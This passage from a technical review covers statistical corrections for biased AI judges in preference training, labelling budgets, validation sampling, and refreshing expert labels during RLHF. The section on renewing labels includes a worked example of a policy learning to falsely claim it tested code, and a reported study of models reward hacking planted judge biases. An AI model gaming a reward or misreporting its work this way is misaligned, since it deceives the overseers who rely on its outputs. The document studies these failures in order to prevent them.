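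In the trusted sample, the judge picks the longer answer 30 percentage points more often than people do, so the correction adds 0.3 × t to the loss. The slope becomes σ(t) − 0.8 + 0.3 = σ(t) − 0.5, and the minimum moves to t = 0. The policy now rates the two answers equally, as people do. The best influence-function test required the developer to know that the judge was biased toward length. This correction does not, but the network has to learn from the trusted pairs which feature the judge got wrong and apply that to the remaining pairs.

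The 0.3 is also an estimate. With 300 trusted pairs of this kind and a judge whose choices are unrelated to people's, the corrected preference has a standard error of about 3.7 points, compared with 2.9 from the trusted labels alone. DB-DPO gives the judge full weight, as the difference estimator does, so an uninformative judge makes the result worse.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, use the same kind of correction to train image generators and show that it amounts to changing the labels. Write 1 for a preference for the first image and 0 for the second. Pairs without a trusted label keep the judge's label. The others get

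judge's label + (all pairs / trusted pairs) × (trusted label − judge's label).

If a quarter of the pairs have trusted labels, the multiplier is 4, and a trusted pair that the judge got wrong has a label of −3 or 4. Labels below 0 or above 1 allow the loss to fall without limit, as with the corrected losses in the previous section. Pham and colleagues fill half of each training batch with trusted pairs, which reduces the multiplier to 2 and the extreme labels to −1 and 2.

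### The regret bound

*Regret* here is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the one that DB-DPO finds. Xia and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, it is at most

(1 / βε) × [ (v / N)^¼ + (v × ν / n)^¼ + √ν × (error in w) ],

where v measures how complex the set of possible policies is, ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, and ε is smaller when the data cover some responses poorly.

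The first term comes from the finite number of AI labels, and a developer can shrink it cheaply by collecting more of them. The second comes from the trusted sample. It contains ν because pairs on which the judge is right contribute nothing to the correction, so there is little to estimate when the judge is rarely wrong. If ν is 0.1, a thousand trusted labels make this term as small as ten thousand would if ν were 1. More labels of either kind shrink the third term only if they also improve the estimate of w. The third term disappears when the trusted pairs come from the same source as the rest.

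The February 2026 version had square roots in the first two terms. The proof in the December revision gives fourth roots, and gives square roots only under further conditions. With fourth roots, halving a term takes sixteen times as many labels, instead of four times as many.

The proof also requires a limit on disagreement that holds for every kind of pair, not just on average. A judge that nearly always makes the wrong choice when the worse answer is longer therefore has a factor ν close to 1, even if it does well on all other pairs, and the bound guarantees no saving from its accuracy on those pairs. The bound also assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that training finds the minimum of the corrected loss, although the revised paper adds a term for training that falls short of the minimum.

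### Estimating preference probabilities directly

The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a single score, so it can't describe people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The paper's second method, DIPO, avoids this assumption. It corrects *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's, again with a penalty for drifting. Each training step works as follows:

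1. The policy writes one response to each prompt in a batch and the reference policy writes two. The judge compares the policy's response with each of the others.
2. The algorithm subtracts the judge's weighted average error on the trusted pairs from the win rate it reports. If the judge gives the policy a win rate of 70% and the weighted error is 12 points, the corrected rate is 58%.
3. The algorithm changes the policy to increase the corrected rate, minus the penalty.

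The weights in the second step reflect how much more likely the current and reference policies are to generate a given pair of responses than the source that generated it. The weights change as the current policy changes, so the correction adjusts to it as long as that policy's responses resemble those in the trusted sample.

Xia and colleagues show that DIPO's estimate of the win rate has the lowest possible variance in large samples. This result covers one policy chosen in advance. Training instead searches for the policy with the highest estimated win rate, and that estimate may be high partly by chance. Xia and colleagues also give a regret bound for training, but it includes a term for how far the algorithm ends up from the best policy, and they do not claim that this term is small for neural networks.

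Efficiency also requires the judge's preference probabilities to approach people's as the data grow. A judge with a lasting bias, the problem the paper addresses, does not meet this condition. The correction still removes the bias if the weights are right, but another estimator may be more precise.

### Results on three tasks

The experiments in the revised paper use small policies (125 million parameters for film reviews and 1.5 billion for the other two tasks) and judges with a deliberate bias:

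| Task | When the judge ignores quality | Agreement with trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | Picks the first review unless the two differ clearly in sentiment | 63.0% |
| Summarising forum posts | Picks the longer summary if the lengths differ by more than 4.5 words | 63.1% |
| Answering a user's question | Picks the response that the judge itself would be much more likely to write | 67.1% |

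A fifth of the pairs have trusted labels, all of which come from models rather than people. A sentiment model labels the film review pairs, and Claude 5.5 Haiku labels the pairs in the other two tasks. For those two tasks, Haiku also evaluates the finished policies, along with GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training.

The table compares DB-DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the same mixture of trusted and AI labels, and with DPO trained on trusted labels for every pair. Win rates for film reviews are against the model before preference training, and those for the other two tasks are against responses from the datasets.

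| Task and evaluator | Mixed labels | DB-DPO | All trusted labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% | 55% |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% | 29% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% | 41% |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% | 35% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% | 31% |

DB-DPO does better than the mixture every time, but on summaries and dialogue most of the gap remains. It improves most on position bias, which shuffling the order of the responses would address with less effort.

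The February version reported a much better result for film reviews, where the correction closed 77% of the gap. But the researchers had flipped 40% of the labels at random in that experiment, and random errors are a poor test of a method for removing bias. Other details of the experiment also changed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the newer one is more relevant to real AI judges.

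The 95% intervals for the win rates are about ±1.1 points for summaries and ±1.9 for dialogue, where the intervals for DB-DPO and the mixture overlap. These intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts. Each win rate comes from a single trained policy, and training again with a different random seed might change it by a point or more.

DIPO did less well. On summaries, its win rate with Haiku was 69.8%, up from 65.6% for IPO on mixed labels, but with GPT-6 Luna it was 67.0%, slightly below IPO's 67.7%. A variant called DIPO+, which adds a second estimate of the win rate based on the trusted labels alone, reached 75.8% with Haiku and 72.2% with GPT-6 Luna.

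Xia and colleagues also varied the share of the 14,764 summary prompts that had trusted labels. These are the win rates according to Haiku:

| Method | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 67.1% | 67.9% | 71.8% | 72.5% |
| DB-DPO | 69.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 76.3% |
| IPO, mixed labels | 65.4% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 67.9% |
| DIPO | 69.0% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 68.2% |
| DIPO+ | 72.0% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

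With about 1,500 trusted labels (10%), DB-DPO did slightly better than ordinary DPO with three times as many. DIPO's win rate fell when the share of trusted labels rose from 20% to 30%. As judged by GPT-6 Luna, it fell from 67.0% to 63.5%, more than five points below uncorrected IPO. More trusted labels should not make a sound correction worse, but one policy per setting is too few to tell whether the method is unstable or this run was unlucky.

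The estimated density ratios made little difference. Replacing them with 1 lowered the win rate on summaries from 74.6% to 74.0% for DB-DPO, from 69.8% to 68.8% for DIPO, and from 75.8% to 74.6% for DIPO+. This may be because the researchers limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, since extreme weights reduce precision. A pair ten times as common in the training data as in the trusted sample therefore gets a weight of only 1.25.

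The same limit restricts DIPO even more. For each pair, its correction depends on the difference between two weights, one for each order of the responses. If the judge is wrong on 37% of pairs, the total correction cannot exceed 0.37 × (1.25 − 0.8) / 2, or about 8 points. But loosening the limit to allow weights between 0.7 and 1.43 reduced the win rates of both DIPO and DIPO+.

### Would the trusted labels alone do as well?

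Xia and colleagues do not report a policy trained on the trusted labels alone, a baseline that is also missing for CleanRM. Such a policy might do well. At the start of training the policy is the reference policy, so t = 0 and σ(t) is one half for every pair. A trusted label then pushes the margin up or down with a force of 0.5, and the square of this force, which determines the noise, is 0.25. In DB-DPO's correction, a trusted pair pushes with a force of 1 if the judge got it wrong and 0 if the judge got it right, so the average square is the rate at which the judge disagrees with the trusted labels. The correction is therefore noisier than ordinary training on the same labels unless the judge agrees with them on more than about 75% of pairs, and the three judges agreed on 63–67%.

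This is only a rough guide, because extra pairs can also keep a large network from overfitting. DIPO+ provides some evidence for it, though. It adds an estimate from the trusted labels alone, which has much the same effect as power tuning in PPI++. With equal weight on both estimates, the judge gets a weight of about one half instead of one. Adding the estimate raised the win rate on film reviews from 73.5% to 86.8%. The extra term also makes the penalty for drifting relatively weaker, which may explain some of the gain.

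Pham and colleagues did include the missing baseline. They trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on 5,000 pairs of images, with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL as judge. It agreed with people on about 83% of the pairs. The scores come from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer:

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
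| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Adding the uncorrected AI labels barely improved on the human labels alone, while the corrected labels did about as well as four times as many human labels. The correction helped less on a second dataset, where the judge agreed with people on 93% of pairs and there was less bias to remove.

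Human raters also preferred the corrected model's images to the uncorrected model's, choosing them 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall, excluding ties. They slightly preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one. The raters did not see images from the model trained on 1,250 human labels, so the most important comparison here, between that model and the corrected one, relies on automatic scores.

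A judge with 83% agreement is above the rough threshold of 75%. Pham and colleagues also tested AI labels that were right only half the time because of random flips. With these labels, the corrected version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.65, better than the uncorrected version (21.56) but worse than the one trained on the 1,250 human labels alone (21.76). The result with CLIP, an older model, does not fit this pattern. CLIP's labels also matched people's only half the time, but the corrected score with CLIP as judge stayed close to the one with Qwen2.5-VL.

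When the image generator being trained also supplied the AI labels, the correction raised the score only from 21.79 to 21.84. The generator had already learned from the human-labelled pairs, so it made too few mistakes on them to represent its mistakes elsewhere.

Another option is to accept some bias, as constrained maximum likelihood does when estimating a pass rate. *ABC-Align* (2026) proposes a correction of this kind for training. The correction outperformed the alternatives at every share of trusted labels, and its lead was largest when those labels were scarcest. This makes sense if noise in the correction does more harm than the bias it leaves.

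### Doubly robust alignment

A similar formula can protect against a different kind of error. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) start with response pairs that all have human labels. They address possible errors in two models that training also relies on: a *preference model*, which predicts which response people would choose, and a reference policy, which is supposed to describe how the responses in the data arose. The reference policy may be wrong if, for example, several different models wrote those responses.

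Their method estimates the policy's win rate as

(win rate that the preference model predicts) + (weighted average of human label − prediction over the labelled pairs).

The weights come from the reference policy. If the preference model is correct, the second part averages zero whatever the weights are. If the reference policy is correct, the second part removes the preference model's error. The estimate is therefore correct in large samples if either model is correct, a property called *double robustness*. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so two errors of 10% leave a bias on the order of 1%.

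Xu and colleagues tested this on a policy for writing film reviews whose true win rate was 68.1%. In different simulations, they replaced the preference model's predictions with random numbers, used the wrong reference policy, or did both. The estimate's error stayed large only when both were wrong.

DIPO has almost the same form, with the AI judge as the preference model. The two methods differ in which labels are available and which they treat as correct. Double robustness protects against a wrong prediction only because the labels in the second part are correct. If a developer used the biased judge's choices as those labels, the doubly robust method would correct the preference model toward the judge's preferences, and a better reference policy would only make it match them more closely.

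## Dividing a labelling budget between cheap and expert labels

CleanRM and DB-DPO take the number of trusted labels as given. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many labels of each kind to buy and which outputs the experts should grade. In 2024, Mallen and Belrose studied how to split a budget between cheap and trusted labels. Medical statisticians have spent much longer studying how to choose which records to check.

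### Weak-to-strong generalization

Mallen and Belrose started from a surprising result at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. The strong model was consistently more accurate than the small one, even though the training rewarded it for copying the small model's mistakes. The researchers call this effect *weak-to-strong generalization*.

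They measure the effect as

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak model's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half on language tasks when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supplied the labels. An extra loss term that rewards confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The effect was particularly weak for reward models, which matter most here.

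The usual explanation for how a strong model can outperform the teacher that labels its training data is that it can already produce most of the right answers, and the labels only have to show it which task to do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines what each model gets right that the other gets wrong. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75% if the two get different examples right.

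This may not hold for human raters. Burns and colleagues point out that a small model's mistakes may be hard for a strong model to imitate, while future models will probably know a great deal about how people behave. A bias that people share could therefore be easier to copy than the errors in these experiments.

### Three ways to spend the money

Mallen and Belrose added trusted labels to this setup. They set imaginary prices of $1 for a trusted label and $0.10 for a weak one. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the weak labels. They trained Llama 3 8B first on weak labels and then on trusted labels for different examples. Each stage ended when performance on held-out labels of the same kind stopped improving, and the held-out labels counted toward the budget. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard question sets for skills such as common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension.

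With a budget of up to about $64, buying only weak labels worked best. The full $64 buys 64 trusted labels or 640 weak ones, and since neither is enough for training to level off, quantity matters more than quality. With $256 to $512, the developer can afford enough weak labels for training to level off, and any money beyond that is better spent on trusted labels. From about $1,024, trusted labels alone are enough.

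The table shows average accuracy on three of the tasks at the best split for each budget:

| Budget | Weak labels, then trusted | Share of labels that are weak | With two worked examples in the prompt | With experts labelling the most uncertain examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% | 82% |
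| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% | 87% |

The third column gives weak labels as a share of all labels, not of spending. When 90% of the labels are weak, they take up a little under half of the budget, so $257 buys about 1,220 weak labels and 135 trusted ones. At $1,025, the 30% of labels that are weak take up only 4% of the spending, so this split is close to buying trusted labels alone. The exact split may not matter much at this budget, because the version with uncertain examples reached the same 82% with 90% weak labels.

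With a $65 budget, putting two worked examples in the prompt helped more than any change in the split between cheap and expert labels, and the examples could have weak labels. The confidence term that had worked for GPT-4 did not help here, as Burns and colleagues also found with smaller models.

The budgets leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model. At the same prices, these would cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving them out is reasonable if the weak model stands in for crowd workers or an existing AI judge, but a developer who had to train the judge first would do better to train the strong model on those labels.

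The best split is quite different when the aim is to measure a pass rate. Cheap labels alone are then never enough, because they cannot reveal their own bias. If an expert label costs r times as much as a judge's grade, the variance of PPI++ for a given budget is lowest with

√(r × ρ² / (1 − ρ²))

judged outputs per expert label, where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of label. For the judge in the running example (ρ² = 0.33) and r = 10, this is 2.2 judged outputs per expert label. But at that price, the judge only breaks even with spending everything on experts. At r = 1,000, the best ratio is 22 and the judge saves about 30% of the cost. Training can make better use of the same cheap labels because the strong model already knows something about the task.

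### Larger models need fewer trusted labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 trusted labels did not reliably elicit knowledge from Llama 3 8B, while 256 elicited most of it from Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 16 examples, so weak labels were not worth buying at any budget.

GPT-4o-mini had advantages besides size. OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions, and the researchers read its answer from its existing "Yes" and "No" outputs, whereas the Llama models had to learn a new output layer. Still, the trend suggests that with today's much larger models, a few dozen trusted labels may be enough for tasks the model already understands. It is weaker evidence about judgements the model's earlier training didn't cover, such as a company's own rules for acceptable answers.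 Mallen and Belrose also warn that their benchmarks contain too many errors to show which labels are best for reaching accuracy above 99%.

### Training in sequence does not estimate the bias

The sequential method never estimates how the weak labels err. No example has both kinds of label, so there is no validation sample. The method uses the trusted labels only to improve the model through further training, as Patrini and colleagues did with clothing images.

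This makes the method robust to a bad judge. A useless judge wastes the money spent on it and gives the second stage a poor starting point, but the method doesn't magnify the judge's errors the way dividing by a small Youden's J does.

The drawback is that no formula gives the amount of bias that remains. If the judge prefers longer answers 80% of the time instead of 50%, as in the DB-DPO example, the model learns that 80% preference in the first stage. The second stage moves it back toward 50%, but with few trusted labels it might stop at 65%, depending on the learning rate and the stopping rule.

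Mallen and Belrose's stopping rule would not detect every bias either. It uses AUROC, which depends only on whether the model ranks good examples above bad ones, so being equally lenient toward every example does not lower a model's score. To measure the remaining bias, a developer can treat the trained model as a new judge and compute its average error on a fresh random sample of trusted labels.

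### Choosing which records to check

The developer also has to choose which items the experts see. Barnatchez and colleagues' checks of HIV patients' records used *two-phase sampling*, in which cheap data on everyone help researchers decide whose records to check. Amorim, Tao and colleagues found in *Two‐phase sampling designs for data validation in settings with covariate measurement error* (2021) that such designs give substantially more precise results than a simple random sample. The best design depended on how the researchers planned to analyze the data.

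The basic rule comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Divide the items into groups, and let group k have N_k items and a standard deviation of σ_k. The variance of the estimated average is lowest when group k receives

n_k = n × N_k σ_k / (sum of N_j σ_j over all groups)

of the n checks. Large groups get more checks, and so do groups whose values vary more. Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters*, explain that if the analysis already uses the cheap data, σ_k should measure only the variation that those data leave unexplained. For the difference estimator, that is the variation in the judge's error.

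Neyman's rule helps only if the developer can tell where the judge is more likely to be wrong. In the running example, the judge's verdict does not indicate this, because about 17% of its passes and 17.5% of its failures are mistakes. Under the rule, experts would label 239 passes and 61 failures, almost exactly the split expected in a random sample of 300.

An HIV clinic in Nashville spends over $60,000 a year checking the records of about 4,000 patients. In *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*, Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues (2023) used 2,012 of these checked records to test how well checking only 200 would have worked. They were studying whether patients who had not been treated for HIV before joining the clinic were more likely to have an AIDS-related illness within a year of starting treatment. The database listed such an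 illness for only 158 patients, and about 63% of those entries were false.

A random sample of 200 would include about 16 of the 158. The researchers instead checked 100 records spread evenly over the four combinations of illness and treatment history, then used the errors they found to choose another 100. On average, these 200 checks included 137 of the 158, and the variance of the estimated effect was 86% lower than with random checks. Matching that variance with random checks would take roughly seven times as many.

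Most of that gain came simply from using recorded illnesses to choose patients. A design that drew equal numbers of patients with and without a recorded illness had a variance only about 15% higher than the two-wave design. In simulations, a third wave added nothing, and the advantage was smallest when the cheap data were least accurate. A developer studying a rare failure, such as code that leaks passwords, could similarly send experts most of the outputs that a judge flags. This works well if the judge seldom misses such failures, as the clinic's database seldom omitted an illness.

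Researchers often have to answer several questions with one set of checks. Yang and colleagues used data from the same clinic to study both deaths and AIDS-related illnesses, with 200 checks in four waves. The database had recorded every death correctly, so their design concentrated on illnesses. It reduced the variance for illnesses by 53% compared with an evenly divided sample, while the variance for deaths remained very small. *Two-Phase Validation Sampling via Principal Components to Improve Efficiency in Multi-Model Estimation* (Lotspeich and Manschot, 2026) proposes a simpler method, which is to combine the cheap measurements into one score and check the people with the highest and lowest scores. In the paper's simulations, this gave the lowest total variance when the true values behind the measurements were correlated, but not when they were independent.

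*Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* found, however, that checking only extreme cases brought small gains, and only when the error was unrelated to the outcome. With regression calibration, it also increased bias and made confidence intervals less reliable. Estimating an average by weighting also requires every item to have some chance of being checked, and the middle cases have none.

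### Active statistical inference

A developer can also set a separate chance of a trusted label for every output. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, do this with a model's own uncertainty. If π is an output's chance of getting a trusted label, the estimate is the average over all N outputs of

F + (Y − F) / π for outputs with a trusted label, and F for the rest.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson correction used earlier for unrepresentative samples, except that the developer now sets the chances on purpose. If they are all equal, it is the difference estimator. The variance is

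(1/N) × (Var(Y) + average of (Y − F)² × (1/π − 1)).

For a fixed number of expert labels, the variance of the estimate is lowest when π, the probability of labelling a given output, is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on that output. This is Neyman's rule applied to single outputs. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method could save over 80% of the labels that an estimate without a model would need. Part of that saving comes from using the model's predictions, which would also have helped if the outputs to label had been chosen at random.

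Choosing which outputs experts grade can also get around Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit, which assumes a random sample. In the earlier example, a judge passed 800 good outputs and failed 100 good and 100 bad ones, and each random expert label was as informative as 1.8 would be without the judge. If experts grade only the failed outputs, each label is as informative as 9. But the developer must already know that the judge never passes a bad output, which labels from the failed outputs can't show.

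Mistakes about where the judge errs can be expensive. Suppose a judge is confident about 9,000 outputs and wrong on 2% of them, and unsure about 1,000 and wrong on half of them, with equally many mistakes in each direction. The table shows three ways to use 300 expert labels, and how many random labels would give the same precision:

| Chance of an expert label | Labels for confident and unsure outputs | Worth, if 2% of confident grades are wrong | Worth, if 10% are wrong |
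|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all outputs | 270 and 30 | 300 | 300 |
| Proportional to the square root of the assumed error rate | 193 and 107 | 520 | 300 |
| Proportional to the assumed error rate | 79 and 221 | 300 | 130 |

In the last column, the developer still assumes 2% when dividing the labels. The square-root rule only loses its advantage, but the rule in the bottom row does less than half as well as random sampling, because a few unexpected errors among the confident grades get very large weights. The simple uncertainty score that Zrnic and Candès give for yes-or-no labels uses the rule in the bottom row. In this example, it is no better than random sampling even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate.

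*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) addresses this weakness by mixing uncertainty-based sampling probabilities with equal ones, according to how reliable the uncertainty scores are. The method is designed never to do worse than random sampling. It suits AI judges because their most damaging errors may be ones they make confidently.

### Choosing examples for training

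Mallen and Belrose also tried choosing the trusted examples by uncertainty. After training on weak labels, they bought trusted labels for the examples where the model's probability was closest to one half. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, and at the other budgets it made no difference. The two-point gain is uncertain, since results varied by one to two points between the three training runs. The experts also can't start until the first stage of training finishes.

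Systematic errors are another reason to expect little from this approach. If the weak labels pass every program with a certain security hole, the model learns to pass them confidently. It is most uncertain where the weak labels contradict one another, so experts would rarely see the programs on which those labels are consistently wrong.

Disagreement between two models can reveal some of these errors. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) compares the reward model with the policy it is about to train. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. Each response gets a conflict score, which is the absolute difference between its standardized reward and its standardized log-probability under the policy. The conflict score is high when a response has a high reward but the policy would seldom write it, or the reverse. Experts label the responses to prompts where the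 two models' rankings of the responses agree least and the average conflict score is highest. The reward model trains on those labels before it is used to train the policy.

In the experiments, the policy was Pythia-6.9B and the reward model Pythia-1B, both small by current standards. For the safety task, they had trained on largely different categories of harm, so each knew things the other did not. Other AI models stood in for the experts. These are the results at the strictest conflict threshold, with another reward model supplying the trusted labels:

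| Extra labels | Harm score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random responses | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| The same number of high-conflict responses | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Labelling high-conflict responses worked better than labelling random ones in all twelve comparisons, across two tasks, three thresholds and two sources of labels. The model that supplied these labels also scored the final policies, but labels from GPT-4o gave similar results, so this overlap does not explain the gain. In a different test, described in the next section, selection made no difference.

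A stricter threshold selects fewer responses, and the random samples shrank by the same amount, yet they also did better at the strictest threshold. Fewer random labels should not help, so something besides the choice of responses probably differed between these runs. This weakens the case for Liu and colleagues' interpretation that better results at strict thresholds are a sign that the method finds the most important responses.

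The conflict score may also depend on response length. A long response has a lower total probability than a short one, so the score tends to flag long responses that the reward model scores highly. This is useful if the reward model overrates long responses, but it may waste expert time if the model's errors have other causes.

Liu and colleagues assume that agreement between the policy and the reward model is mostly safe, because the policy is already good. This is doubtful when both learned from the same biased feedback, since they would agree on the same mistakes and experts would never see them. A developer who uses conflict between the two models to choose most of the training examples that experts label should therefore keep some of the budget for a random sample, which can reveal errors the models share and measure how often the trained model is wrong.

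## Renewing expert labels as the trained model changes

CleanRM and DB-DPO use trusted labels collected before training. As the policy changes, its outputs become less like the ones that were labeled. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) instead collects new expert labels during training.

### Why a correction that held at the start fails

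Suppose the policy in the running example writes programs, and in 1% of its outputs it falsely claims to have tested the code. Of the outputs without this claim, 70% are good and the judge passes 80%. Of the outputs with it, 50% are good and the judge passes all of them. Experts grade 300 random outputs, about three of which contain the claim. The judge's pass rate is about 10 points too high on average, so the developer subtracts 10 points from it.

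Training then rewards the policy for making the claim, because outputs with it always pass:

| Outputs with the claim | Truly good | Judge's pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 20% | 66% | 84% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 52% | 98% | 88% |

The corrected rate rises by 18 points while true quality falls by 18. This is over-optimisation, although in practice quality usually rises first, while the policy is still learning things the judge is right about. Collecting ten times as many labels on the original policy's outputs would still give a correction of 10 points. A correction that varies by output, like CleanRM's, could in principle detect the problem, but it would have only three examples to learn from.

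Even unlimited labels on the original policy's outputs may not be enough to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that if the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the old outputs is generally not the best fit for the new ones.

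It is hard to predict when a model will start to exploit a judge's bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge by adding a bonus for features such as self-praise or particular words. They trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score and used the judge's score without the bonus to measure quality. In six of eight runs, the combined score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The two scores began to diverge as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, and tended to do so sooner when the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers. On a health benchmark, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

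### Ye and Benton's procedure

1. The policy trains on scores from a cheap AI judge.
2. The expert grades fresh outputs as training continues. When the judge's scores keep rising but the expert's do not, training stops.
3. The expert grades a new sample of the current policy's outputs and explains each grade in writing.
4. The developer uses this feedback to update the judge.
5. Training continues with the updated judge until the policy over-optimises again.

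One way to update the judge is to change only its prompt, by adding graded examples or a new rubric that a language model writes after comparing the judge's critiques with the expert's. The other is to fine-tune the judge on the expert's written gradings.

Ye and Benton tested the procedure on two tasks, using stronger language models as the experts. In the first, Qwen3-8B writes short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiques each one and scores it from 0 to 100. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for alignment research and plans the best first experiment, which one researcher should be able to finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 grades the plans on a scale where 50 represents a median alignment researcher's work.

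The results below are shares of the *performance gap*, where 0% is the policy before training and 100% is a policy trained directly on the expert's scores. The number in brackets is how many times fewer expert samples each method used than direct training.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by prompting | up to 35% (50 times fewer) | up to 35% (30 times fewer) |
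| Updated by fine-tuning | about 80% (up to 20 times fewer) | – |
| Updated by fine-tuning, more samples | 100% (3 times fewer) | 100% (10 times fewer) |

Prompting helped with stories, but on research plans it did no better than the uncorrected judge, which was much stronger there than on stories. Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks.

This approach uses fewer expert gradings, but it still needs thousands. For stories, the version that closed the whole gap started with 20,000 and added 10,000 in each later round. The smallest version started with 3,000 and added 1,500. Starting with far fewer backfired because fine-tuning the judge on a small number of gradings at first made it agree less with the expert. If a human expert needed 15 minutes to read and critique a story, the smallest version's first 4,500 gradings would take 1,125 hours.

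The best evidence that the labels have to come from the changing policy is a test in which Ye and Benton restarted training from the original Qwen3-8B, using judges from different rounds. The judges all agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's outputs, but after several hundred steps the later judges agreed with the expert more. The second- and third-round judges closed the whole gap, but the first-round judge, which had learned only from the original policy's outputs, did not. The later judges had also learned from more gradings, which may explain part of their advantage.

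### Written feedback and scores

Ye and Benton also trained a judge to predict only the expert's score, without the critique. Although it had as much data as the largest version, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. The judge trained on full critiques remained useful for much longer. Each update brought the score-only judge's scores back into line with the expert's, but they diverged again within a few hundred steps.

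A judge trained on the expert's comments without the scores closed about 80% of the gap, as much as one trained on the same number of complete gradings. This is useful for work with human experts, who may find it easier to describe what is wrong with a story than to choose between scores of 62 and 65. However, the judge trained only on scores produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, so comparing it with them does not separate the benefit of the expert's comments from the benefit of reasoning before scoring.

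Choosing which samples the expert graded did not help, whereas choosing high-conflict responses did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. All these results come from one or two training runs per method. Ye and Benton report that runs with identical data could differ considerably, though less than runs with different methods did.

### Fresh labels in ordinary RLHF

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated labelling with comparisons instead of written critiques. The experiment used a policy of 410 million parameters and a much larger reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the large model labelled the answers, and a new small reward model learned from the labels. After one round, a policy that had moved far from its starting point received negative scores from the large model.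 After four rounds, scores stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest ones, as expected, since it provided up to four times as much data. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was also safest, because policies that continued from a badly over-optimised version often never recovered. Ye and Benton continue from the last version, so it is important that they stop training before the policy becomes badly over-optimised.

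Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, go further and update both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their policy did as well as one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the original policy's outputs. They project that this reduction would reach a thousandfold at a million comparisons, but the projection extends a fitted curve well beyond the data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the comparisons and also judged the final policies.

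Choosing what to label did help here. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compared the pair whose winner 100 small reward models disagreed about most. The difference in results may have to do with the kind of feedback. Two random responses to a simple question can be "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and comparing them gives the reward model almost no information. A critique of a thousand-word story is probably informative whichever story the expert reads.

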